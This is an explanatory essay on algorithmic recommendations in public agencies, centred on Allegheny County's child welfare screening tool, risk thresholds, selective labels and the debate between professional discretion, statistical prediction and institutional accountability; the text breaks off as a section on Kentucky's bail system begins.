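# Automated recommendations and professional discretion in public institutions: who should decide, how accurately, and who answers for it

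## What these systems recommend and what staff still decide

Public bodies use software that recommends what staff should do next in a case. A child welfare office uses it to score families that callers report. A tax authority uses it to sort returns into those that a computer settles and those that an official must read. Other systems recommend which jobseeker to send on a training programme, or which patient a nurse should see first. The official usually keeps the final say, at least formally. The arguments about these systems concern how far staff should defer to the software, whether their departures from it help or harm, and who answers for a decision that turns out badly.

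A prediction is an estimate of how likely an outcome is in a given case, and staff often receive it as a risk score. A recommendation is a proposed action, such as "investigate". The software usually derives it from the prediction, by recommending action when the score is above a threshold. An accurate prediction does not determine what anyone should do, though people often confuse predictions with recommendations. An override is a staff decision that departs from the recommendation, and adherence is the share of recommendations that staff follow.

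### One call to a child welfare hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When a caller to the county's hotline alleges abuse or severe neglect, state law requires an investigation and the tool plays no part, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). For a lesser allegation, such as a neighbour's report that two children are often alone in the evening, the county may either investigate ("screen in") or dismiss the report ("screen out").

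*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, from the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), describes the next steps. A call screener checks the caller's account against official records, adds any other members of the household and runs the tool. The tool uses the county's existing records on these people, including earlier child welfare reports, jail and juvenile probation records and use of behavioural health services. It predicts the probability that a judge will order each child's removal from home within two years, then converts that probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers a twentieth of the cases in the developers' data, so a 20 puts a child among the riskiest 5% but doesn't mean that removal is almost certain. The ACLU notes that fewer than half of the children with the top score are later removed from home.

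A household's score is the highest score of any child in it. Under the thresholds in force in April 2024, if the score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software pre-selects an investigation as the recommended action. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it pre-selects dismissal. In all other cases, the screener sees a number and no recommendation. Supervisors can override either recommendation, and regularly do. If the county investigates, the investigator never sees the score.

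*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the same hotline, describes the tool as an aid for calls that leave the risk unclear, because the county holds hundreds of data items and a screener can hardly use them systematically on every call. But screeners also have soft information, which is what staff know about a case or a colleague that the system's data do not record. Examples are a caller's hesitation or a remark that an aunt comes round at six. Soft information is a common reason for wanting a person involved in the decision. A common worry is that this person will show automation bias, which means following a system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong.

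### The choices behind the score

Other people make most of the choices that produce a score before a screener sees it. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the choices behind the tool's second version, which replaced the first in late 2018.

| Step | Choice in Allegheny County | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only reports that the county may lawfully dismiss | State law |
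| Outcome to predict | Court-ordered removal within two years | Developers and county |
| Data | County records; birth records came in with the second version, public benefit records went out | Developers, within what the county collects |
| Model | LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors; it kept 126 of 451 variables | Developers |
| Score on screen | One score or label for the household | Developers and county |
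| Threshold and default | Which scores and ages trigger a pre-selected answer | County leadership and developers, with input from front-line staff |
| The call itself | Investigate or dismiss | Call screener; supervisor for an override |

Of these choices, the outcome to predict is the least visible to a screener and probably the most consequential. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the same child again. The developers dropped that outcome, partly because repeated calls can come from custody disputes and partly because referral is the most racially disproportionate stage. But removal is a decision by courts and agencies, so a model trained to predict it may learn how they react rather than how children fare.

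Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged this concern and compared the scores with hospital records. The odds of a hospital visit for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after others. They ran the same comparison for cancer, which neglect should not cause. The link was weak across all children, at 1.23, and the margin of error included no effect. Among non-Black children, however, it was 1.68 and statistically significant, which leaves some doubt about how specifically the score tracks maltreatment. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's public page, includes none of this and describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm".

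How the software combines scores also affects which households are labelled high-risk. In an ACLU example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The call concerns the youngest, but the eldest child's score puts the whole household under the high-risk protocol. In the audit's data, this method labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The audit argues more generally that developers treat such decisions as technical when they are policy decisions. It quotes a 2017 footnote in which the developers called one cut-off for including variables in the model "rather arbitrary".

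The thresholds have also changed. In 2019 the low-risk default applied only to scores below 11 in households where every child was at least 12, which was 4% of referrals. Another 24% fell under the high-risk protocol, and the remaining 72% came with no recommendation. By 2024 the low-risk default covered scores of up to 12 and households with children as young as seven. A family could therefore get a different recommendation in 2024 than in 2019 even if its circumstances were the same.

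Judging by official documents, families had little part in these choices. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) reports that the county's process evaluation names service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, among other outside participants. People at community meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families. Researchers had documented a challenge through work with affected families, but no official document records it as an input to the design, even one that the county considered and rejected.

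### Recommendations about people and about work

The Allegheny tool makes recommendations about members of the public, as do systems that advise a judge to detain a defendant or a doctor to refer a patient. Other systems make recommendations about work, such as which caseworker takes a new family, which bed a patient gets, or when someone must deal with a file. These systems direct staff, and the relevant soft information may concern a colleague, for instance that the caseworker with the shortest list has just come back from sick leave.

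The two kinds overlap in practice. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, observe that algorithms already decide where police forces send their capacity, which allocates officers' work and also affects how much policing residents are exposed to. They also describe the Dutch tax authority, where a computer settles about 90% of 11 million returns a year and fraud-risk rules set the rest aside for officials. These rules ration staff time, but they also determine which taxpayers face scrutiny by a person. A taxpayer can appeal against an assessment, but selection for review is seldom issued as a decision that anyone could contest.

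### Discretion and professional autonomy

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful courses of action in a case, which may include doing nothing. Hupe's (2013) *Dimensions of Discretion* separates the freedom that rules grant from the way officials use it. The distinction matters for any system with an override button, because a supervisor may reject no recommendations even if the rules allow rejecting all of them.

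The standard account of why officials have this discretion is political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers, judges and others who deal directly with citizens, and argued that they make policy as well as carry it out, because their individual decisions add up to what the agency does. Detailed rules do not remove this discretion. Welfare regulations, for example, were so long and changed so often that staff could apply them only selectively.

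Lipsky thought discretion would persist because many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme, and because the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and clients' belief that the person across the desk can help them. But the book criticises front-line practice, in which large caseloads push staff into shortcuts and, at worst, favouritism and stereotyping. Lipsky's work therefore supports the case for constraining officials with software as readily as the case for protecting them from it.

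Professional autonomy is an occupation's standing to judge cases by its own training and standards, which includes discretion in single cases. According to Hupe, others grant an occupation this autonomy because of its reputation for expertise. Lipsky gives the example of the hospital system for American veterans, which barred doctors from treating outpatients unless they were awaiting admission. Doctors appear to have followed their own view of proper treatment by putting patients they never meant to admit on the pre-admission list. When the system began to allow outpatient care, the list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months.

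Two decades later, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that computers were moving discretion away from the officials who handled cases. They traced the change through Dutch student grants. Officials once knew many applicants personally and judged each on their circumstances. A woman could get a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the 1960s, at first to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision, and officials could do little more than accept or reject it. In practice, they pressed a button to accept. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms and the computer decided; a person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later, applicants entered their own data.

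Bovens and Zouridis described this as a street-level bureaucracy that had become a screen-level one and was turning into a system-level one. The arbitrary judgements about sewing disappeared. But designers still had to turn the statute into code, define its vague terms and decide which databases to connect, and they now held the discretion that mattered. They could also get the law wrong. An administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student finance system. Bovens and Zouridis worried about accountability, the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Hierarchies, objection procedures and courts had developed around the official who handles a case, and it was unclear who checked the designers.

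They limited their claim to large agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Child protection fits the pattern only in part. No statute lists the conditions under which a neighbour's worry warrants an investigation, so Allegheny County uses a statistical estimate where the Dutch system used a legal rule, and it keeps the human screener. Front-line staff can also keep some discretion under automation, because those who can no longer change a decision can sometimes still choose what to enter into the system. In a 2020 follow-up, Zouridis and colleagues reported that software engineers and a new group of data analysts were gaining discretion, but they also cited Dutch research in which officials still had room for interpretation, though the computer system hid it.

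### What a flag means, and where to set the threshold

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 500 (5%) are serious. Its tool flags 60% of the serious cases and 10% of the rest, which comes to 300 serious cases and 950 others. Only 24% of the 1,250 flagged cases are serious.

Most flagged cases are harmless, even though the tool correctly leaves 90% of harmless cases unflagged. There are 9,500 harmless cases, so the tool still flags 950 of them, about three times the 300 serious cases it flags. A flag nonetheless raises the chance that a case is serious from 5% to 24%. About 2% of the 8,750 unflagged cases are serious, so the tool missed 200 serious cases.

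These proportions depend on the caseload at each site, meaning each hospital, county, school or office that uses the same system. If only 1% of a site's 10,000 cases were serious, a tool with the same error rates would flag 60 serious cases and 990 others, so fewer than 6% of its flags would be right.

The agency can also move the threshold. With the same model and the original caseload, the results might look like this:

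| Threshold | Serious cases flagged | Other cases flagged | Share of flags that are serious | Serious cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 380 | 34% | 300 |
| Middle | 300 | 950 | 24% | 200 |
| Low | 400 | 2,375 | 14% | 100 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 100 more serious cases but adds 570 false alarms, about six for each extra case. Lowering it from middle to low finds another 100 but adds about 14 false alarms for each. Whether to lower the threshold depends on how bad it is to miss an endangered child compared with sending an investigator to a family that did not need one.

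If *M* is the harm of a missed case, *F* the harm of a false alarm and *p* the probability that a case is serious, acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which makes the threshold *F* / (*F* + *M*). An agency that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm should act on any case with a probability above 10%, and should choose the middle of the three thresholds in the table. A statistician can calculate the threshold from that ratio, but setting the ratio requires a judgement about children, families and the use of state power, so it is a policy decision even when a software team makes it. Budgets also matter, because the low threshold requires more than twice as many investigations as the middle one.

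Developers often report accuracy without reference to a threshold. Vaithianathan and colleagues report a figure of 76% for the second Allegheny model, which means that if one randomly picks a child whom a court later removed and another whom no court removed, the model gives the first the higher score about 76 times in 100. The figure was 77% for non-Black children and 74% for Black children. It measures how well the model ranks cases, and an agency could use that ranking with any of the three thresholds above.

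### Outcomes that nobody observes

The arithmetic depended on knowing which cases were truly serious. Agencies often learn this only for the cases on which they acted, so they cannot measure the accuracy of their other decisions from the data. This is called the selective labels problem.

For example, the Allegheny model's developers extracted 82,211 records, each pairing one child with one referral, but built the model on the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the other 36,410. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates how likely the outcome is for a person an official was already worried about, not for any given person.

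Soft information, which staff hear but don't record, makes this worse. Suppose two families have identical records. The screener dismisses the report on the first after hearing that a grandmother has moved in. The screener hears nothing similar about the second, and an investigation leads to removal. The data contain only the second family, so the model links the shared record to removal and overstates the risk for families like the first. The recorded variables don't reveal the mistake. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the possibility that a decision-maker sees more than the algorithm as an added obstacle to judging whether an algorithm would improve on human decisions. Bail data have the same gap because detention hides whether the defendant would have come to court, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*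 (2025) points out. One partial remedy, developed in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), is to compare lenient judges with strict ones.

### The kinds of system in use in 2026

Much of this technology is fairly simple. Dutch tax returns are processed using pre-defined rules. The second version of Allegheny County's tool used LASSO, a form of regression. Its developers also tried random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, but chose LASSO after weighing accuracy for the highest-risk group, equal accuracy by race and ease of maintenance. The alternative to such tools is more often a paper assessment than unaided judgement. Allegheny County DHS reported in 2024 that about two thirds of American states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a risk assessment that caseworkers fill in by hand. According to the ACLU, child welfare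 agencies in at least 11 states were using predictive tools by 2021.

Language models are newer than scoring tools, and agencies are mostly trying them on case notes, which scoring tools have largely ignored. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families' cases open for too long. They used Llama 3.1, a language model that can run on an agency's own machines, to find notes relevant to the goals in a family's service plan. The model could help show whether a case was progressing or had drifted. It failed to detect the turning points that take social work training to recognise, and practitioners most wanted help with these. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so stronger models may not have the same weakness.

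An automated assistant that summarizes a family's file can steer a caseworker's decision through what it leaves out, even if it predicts no stated outcome, applies no threshold and recommends nothing the caseworker could override. An agency that measures only how often caseworkers follow recommendations would not notice this influence.

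## Three views on how much weight a recommendation should carry

Suppose a call screener in Allegheny County sees "high-risk protocol" on the screen but has just heard something reassuring on the phone. Writers hold three main views about what should happen next. Some think the screener should decide, because the screener has information about the family that the tool lacks. Others think the screener should normally follow the tool, because people judge such cases inconsistently and are often less accurate than a formula. A third group thinks nobody should count on the screener to catch the tool's mistakes, and the county should have to show that the tool and its users work well together before adopting the tool.

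### Professionals should keep the last word

The case for professional judgement starts from Lipsky's point that many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka developed this idea in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), and Reuben Binns (2020) applied it to algorithms. Green (2021) explains their reasoning sympathetically in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* before criticising the policies governments have based on it.

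Part of the argument concerns soft information. In the earlier example of an agency with 10,000 reports, the tool flagged 1,250 cases, of which 300 (24%) were serious. Suppose a screener learns on the phone that a grandmother has moved in to look after the children, which is true of 10% of the serious flagged cases and 40% of the harmless ones. That makes 30 serious cases and 380 harmless ones, so the chance that this case is serious is about 7%. This is below the earlier example's 10% threshold, so the screener is right to dismiss the report even though the tool recommends an investigation.

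The screener in this example starts from the score and adds a fact. Someone who has all of the tool's information and something more can in principle always do at least as well as the tool, but in practice the screener has to know roughly how much weight to give the extra fact. Nobody keeps data on the grandmothers, so the 10% and the 40% are only impressions from past cases.

Officials also have to serve several aims at once. Green reports Zacka's argument that public policies contain vague and conflicting goals, which an official with discretion can balance according to a person's circumstances. A judge deciding on bail might consider how jail would affect a defendant's job and children, as well as the risk of another crime. A pretrial risk score leaves out those effects. Lipsky called the conflict between impartiality and attention to each case an "essential paradox". If there is no objectively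 correct balance between the two, even a perfect forecast of one outcome cannot determine the right decision.

Binns argues that, however accurate a tool is, justice to an individual requires human judgement whenever a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. A family could therefore object that nobody had considered its case even if the tool had classified it correctly. Many people seem to share this objection. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanizing to have an algorithm evaluate them, and protesters have carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms". But the argument does not apply to every government decision. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, and few people would want an official to weigh the ethics of a routine tax refund.

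English administrative law has a related rule. A public body given discretion by Parliament may adopt a policy for using it, but must not "fetter" that discretion by applying the policy so rigidly that it refuses to consider exceptions. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), officials could subsidize industrial equipment but had a policy of refusing any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the refusal to subsidize them, because officials may follow a policy as long as they remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

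Oswald, in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, sees the long-standing English rules on discretionary power as a promising way to regulate public bodies' use of algorithms. By analogy with *British Oxygen*, a council could probably adopt a threshold as its normal practice but could not forbid caseworkers from ever departing from it. This gives professional judgement limited support, because the rule requires officials to listen, and an official who listens carefully and then follows the recommendation 99 times in 100 has complied. The rule also applies only where the law has granted discretion, so it would do little for an applicant whose entitlement depends on a fixed formula.

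### Staff should normally follow the recommendation

Psychologists were collecting evidence for the opposite conclusion long before public offices had computers. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces this evidence to a 1928 study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted the good and bad signs. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

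Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, turned such comparisons into a general argument in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The dispute is about how to combine information, which Meehl distinguished from the kind of information being combined. For example, a formula can include a nurse's impression that a patient is withdrawn, and a clinician can interpret a numerical test score by intuition. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared clinicians with a formula. Once a statistical error in one study was taken into account, the formula had done at least as well as the clinicians in all of them.

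In one of these studies, from 1943, counsellors predicted new college students' grades. They had each student's aptitude score and school record, along with a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and the school record did about as well as the counsellors for female students and better for male students.

By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, on subjects as varied as parole, psychiatric diagnosis, business failure and military training. They counted a difference in accuracy as meaningful if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never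 had less. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, and clinicians' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the formula.

Because so many studies ended in ties, the evidence that a formula is rarely worse than professional judgment is stronger than the evidence that it is usually better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formula's average advantage at about 10% and finds the formula substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count a tie in the formula's favour because formulas are generally cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

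According to Grove and Meehl, a simple formula can match or beat a better-informed expert mainly because people do not weigh facts consistently. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this with 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using the results of a personality questionnaire. He built a formula to imitate each clinician's ratings. Every formula predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's own weights the same way every time. The gain was small, but 15 studies have reproduced it.

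Meehl also gave an example of soft information. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody should follow the formula in this case, but Grove and Meehl deny that most professional overrides resemble it. A hip cast is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone from going to the cinema, while a parole board's hunch about a prisoner's character is neither easy to verify nor a near-certain guide to what the prisoner will do.

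They support this with arithmetic. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction in 1,000 cases and disagree in 200 of them. They are equally accurate where they agree, so any difference in their totals must come from the 200 disagreements, in each of which exactly one is right. If the formula is right in 700 cases overall and the clinician in 660, the formula must have been right in 120 of the disagreements and the clinician in 80. A clinician who is less accurate than the formula overall must therefore have been wrong more often than right when departing from it, however many memorable successes they had.

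The arithmetic is sound, but it counts every kind of disagreement together, including cases in which the clinician noticed nothing special and merely weighed the same facts inconsistently. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that good broken-leg overrides could be among these, and that discouraging them might make clinicians less accurate. They knew of no study of the question and advised overriding only for clear-cut reasons. Their evidence also differs from the situation at the Allegheny hotline, because the studies compared clinicians with formulas, whereas the screener sees the score before deciding what to do.

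Grove and Meehl also reject the complaint that using statistics insults the individual. A patient considering a dangerous operation wants to know how often it works, and would not be satisfied with a surgeon who replied that every patient is unique. They argue that professionals who choose a less accurate method because it feels warmer are using the client to meet their own emotional needs. This is a good answer to someone who finds formulas cold, but a weaker one to Binns, who wants somebody to weigh the ethical features of a case, which a measure of accuracy does not capture.

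The best-known modern case for following predictions is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). It studies bail because American judges make millions of bail decisions a year, and each depends on a concrete prediction of what the defendant would do if released. To get around the selective labels problem, the study used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and records show what those people did next. The researchers had an algorithm pick the riskiest defendants whom lenient judges had released, and counted them as jailed until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They then compared the amount of crime under the algorithm's choices with the amount under the stricter judges.

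In one simulation, using the algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also considered the argument that judges have other aims, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial inequity. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and reported that racial disparities could be reduced at the same time. These results answer the argument for aims that can be measured in court data, but not for others, such as concern for the defendant's job or children. The figures also assume that the algorithm's ranking determines who goes to jail, so they don't show what judges would do if they received a recommendation.

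Mullainathan, one of the study's co-authors, describes a broader failure in criminal justice, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and the same judge is inconsistent from day to day. This would be troubling even if the judges' average accuracy were good, because a defendant's freedom would still depend on which judge was sitting. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, makes a similar argument about automation in government in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023). He argues that applying rules consistently removes capriciousness and so promotes the rule of law. He adds that a well-built system can leave an audit trail, which would help citizens and reviewers understand how officials had used their power.

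These arguments tend to leave out a drawback of consistency. If one screener misjudges a certain kind of family, another may not, but a formula that makes the same mistake will make it every time, in every office that uses it, until somebody notices.

### The institution must justify the system or not use it

Many governments have tried to combine the advantages of both approaches by adopting an algorithm and requiring a person to oversee it. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, court rulings and official documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone; the best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Fourteen emphasize that staff keep their discretion, and ten of these concern American risk assessment tools, including Allegheny County's. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but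 none defines it precisely.

Green argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right, often without knowing how the algorithm reached it, is harder than making one. Green concludes from the experimental research that people usually choose the wrong recommendations to override, and that explanations and training do not solve the problem. Green acknowledges contrary evidence from the Allegheny hotline, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and leaves open whether better design would help. Asking staff to make a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, for example, appears to help.

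Green argues that if people cannot oversee an algorithm well, requiring them to do so makes matters worse, because it reassures legislators and the public about tools they might otherwise reject. It also lets agencies promote an algorithm and then play down its role when criticised. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm merely a "second opinion" for staff to review. When something goes wrong, managers and vendors can blame the member of staff who was supposed to catch the error, a role the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible, since they had chosen to use a system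 that the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green finds the same confusion in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that never changes one is pointless. The court could reply that a score might change the outcome of a close case without determining it alone. But judges would then have to give the score the right weight, and Green doubts they can.

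Green argues that some uses of algorithms, such as facial recognition by police, should be off limits however accurate they become. For other uses, the algorithm's role should depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests, the algorithm can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement may do harm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may bring in the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

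The agency would have to produce this research before adopting the system. Green suggests testing the system in experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring it after launch. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments report on what they want to use and why, and the city council approves or rejects the technology at a public meeting.

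This proposal would place responsibility on the people who choose the tool, the outcome and the threshold. But Green offers much more evidence that front-line staff cannot judge algorithms than that councils can, and concedes that properly involving the public remains an open challenge. A busy council could approve a report with as little thought as a busy official gives to a recommendation.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further and question whether agencies should base decisions on such predictions at all. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. The definition covers the Allegheny tool, but not software that applies a written benefits rule or a model used to send police patrols to particular areas.

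Wang and colleagues open with a fictional American state that abolishes its minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers with a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first. But neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so the scheme disadvantages some racial and economic groups, and families try to improve their children's scores by moving to wealthier areas. Teenagers who are refused a licence can appeal but cannot find out what counted against them. Wang and colleagues expect readers to dislike the scheme, and argue that people tolerate real systems with the same faults because they have grown used to them.

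They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight with serious consequences, and checked each against seven objections.

| Objection | How the problem arises | Example from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The model estimates how likely an outcome is, not whether acting would change it | A student is likely to drop out because of a move to another city, so extra support is much less likely to help |
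| The target is not what the agency cares about | The data contain only a stand-in for the real goal | ImpactPro, a tool for finding patients with high medical needs, predicts their healthcare costs, which also depend on access to care |
| The training data do not match the place of use | Populations differ | In some areas that use the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so its thresholds cause too much detention |
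| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Data capture only part of a life, and some acts are impulsive | A model with two variables predicts about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If an outcome is more common in one group, a score that means the same in both groups cannot produce equal false-alarm rates | COMPAS has different false-alarm rates for different racial groups |
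| People need a way to contest decisions | Explanations and appeals use up the time that the tool was meant to save | The Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | A score creates incentives | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to take less care of their own |

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven objections is partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to secrecy and a lack of research. They also describe the Allegheny tool as predicting both repeated referrals and removal from home. Only its first version predicted both, but their objection applies to predicting removal too.

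Their conclusion depends on the fairly modest premise that the public accepted these systems because developers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a system that fails to deliver them has lost its justification. Because the same flaws recurred, Wang and colleagues would presume any new system of this kind illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids them. They would demand more of public bodies than of companies, and more when the consequences are severe, when people have no alternative provider, or when the decision imposes a burden. The abstract of the version published in 2024 states the thesis without the phrase "presumptively illegitimate" and says instead that these systems "fail on [their] own terms".

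They propose several alternatives, including simpler scores that people can check, broad eligibility categories, lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and reducing the shortage that made rationing necessary. They accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would either leave its flaws in place or cause other serious harm. This qualification matters because several of the objections also apply to officials. A judge who relies on intuition also struggles to predict social outcomes, and never finds out what the people sent to jail would have done if released.

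To show the limits of prediction, Wang and colleagues cite a finding that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. Lin, Jung and colleagues reproduced that result under similar conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), but found that algorithms predicted better than people in the three other datasets they examined. The gap was especially large when participants did not immediately learn whether each answer was right, and working officials seldom get such immediate feedback. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more detailed information. But an algorithm can predict better than people and still not be accurate enough to justify locking someone up.

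Wang and colleagues disagree with Kleinberg mainly about what a prediction is good for. In 2015 Kleinberg and others compared some policy problems to deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the weather, so a good forecast is enough to decide. Pretrial detention comes fairly close to the umbrella case, because a jailed defendant cannot skip court. Wang and colleagues reply that the comparison leaves out other options, such as helping defendants get to court, and that they have found no real problem in which the best intervention follows from a prediction alone. They also cite evidence that higher bail can make reoffending more likely.

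Grove and Meehl had already answered a version of this objection from clinicians who said they wanted to change behaviour, not predict it. They replied that anyone who chooses an intervention relies on a prediction about its effects. That is true, but most risk scores do not predict those effects. The Allegheny score, for example, does not estimate how much safer a child would be if an investigator visited.

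### Where the views agree

None of these writers thinks that a prediction settles what to do. Kleinberg and colleagues call for clarity about the link between predictions and decisions, and Green would give algorithms the largest role in decisions that require little besides prediction. None of them defends an official who approves every recommendation without thinking, since the agency would be paying for a check it did not get.

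The two sides also agree more on individual cases than their rhetoric suggests. Grove and Meehl would override a formula when a fact such as a broken leg clearly invalidates its prediction, and Green would let a well-tested algorithm make most of the decisions that need little discretion. They also agree somewhat on technology. Wang and colleagues note that staff using a well-designed formula by hand can often be about as accurate as a machine-learning model, and Grove and Meehl likewise report that simple equal weights do remarkably well. Both sides want agencies to record how their decisions turn out. Grove and Meehl suggested that a clinic could have a supervised clerk count correct and incorrect predictions.

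The three views differ on who should have to prove their case. Grove and Meehl tell policymakers not to believe professionals who offer only their own experience as proof that a method works. Green, like Wang and colleagues, puts the burden on the agency and the developer. The difference matters most when an agency has no good evidence either way. Green would then normally leave the decision to staff, whereas Grove and Meehl would see no reason to trust the staff's judgement over a formula that had worked elsewhere.

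### The questions that divide them

Much of the rest of the disagreement turns on matters of fact:

- Do recommendations change what staff decide? If staff decide as they would have done anyway, an agency will not get the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues calculated, and defenders of discretion have less to fear.
- Can staff refuse a recommendation in practice? The rule against fettering discretion assumes that an official can make an exception. An official who has the formal right to override but no time to use it, or who expects trouble for doing so, may never make one.
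- Do overrides make decisions more accurate? Defenders of discretion expect soft information to help, Grove and Meehl expect broken legs to be rare, and Green expects staff to override in the wrong places.
- Are people better off when agencies act on predictions? An accurate score could still send families to a service that does nothing for them, as Wang and colleagues warn, so accuracy alone cannot answer this.
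- Do results from one site hold at others? Grove and Meehl thought that a formula would usually lose too little accuracy in a new clinic to fall behind the clinicians there. Wang and colleagues point to a sepsis tool from the software company Epic. The company claimed that it ranked patients correctly at least 76% of the time, but a study published after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it found a figure of 63%.
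- Who can be held to account when a recommendation is wrong? Defenders of discretion can point to an official with a name and a duty to give reasons. Green thinks that this official is often the wrong person to blame, and wants the leaders who adopted the system to answer for it.

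## How far a recommendation changes what staff decide

When an agency introduces a risk tool, staff usually start getting risk estimates and advice on how to act on them at the same time. If their decisions change, either could be the cause. Kentucky's bail system introduced the two separately. Judges there could hear a defendant's predicted risk before a 2011 law added recommendations based on it.

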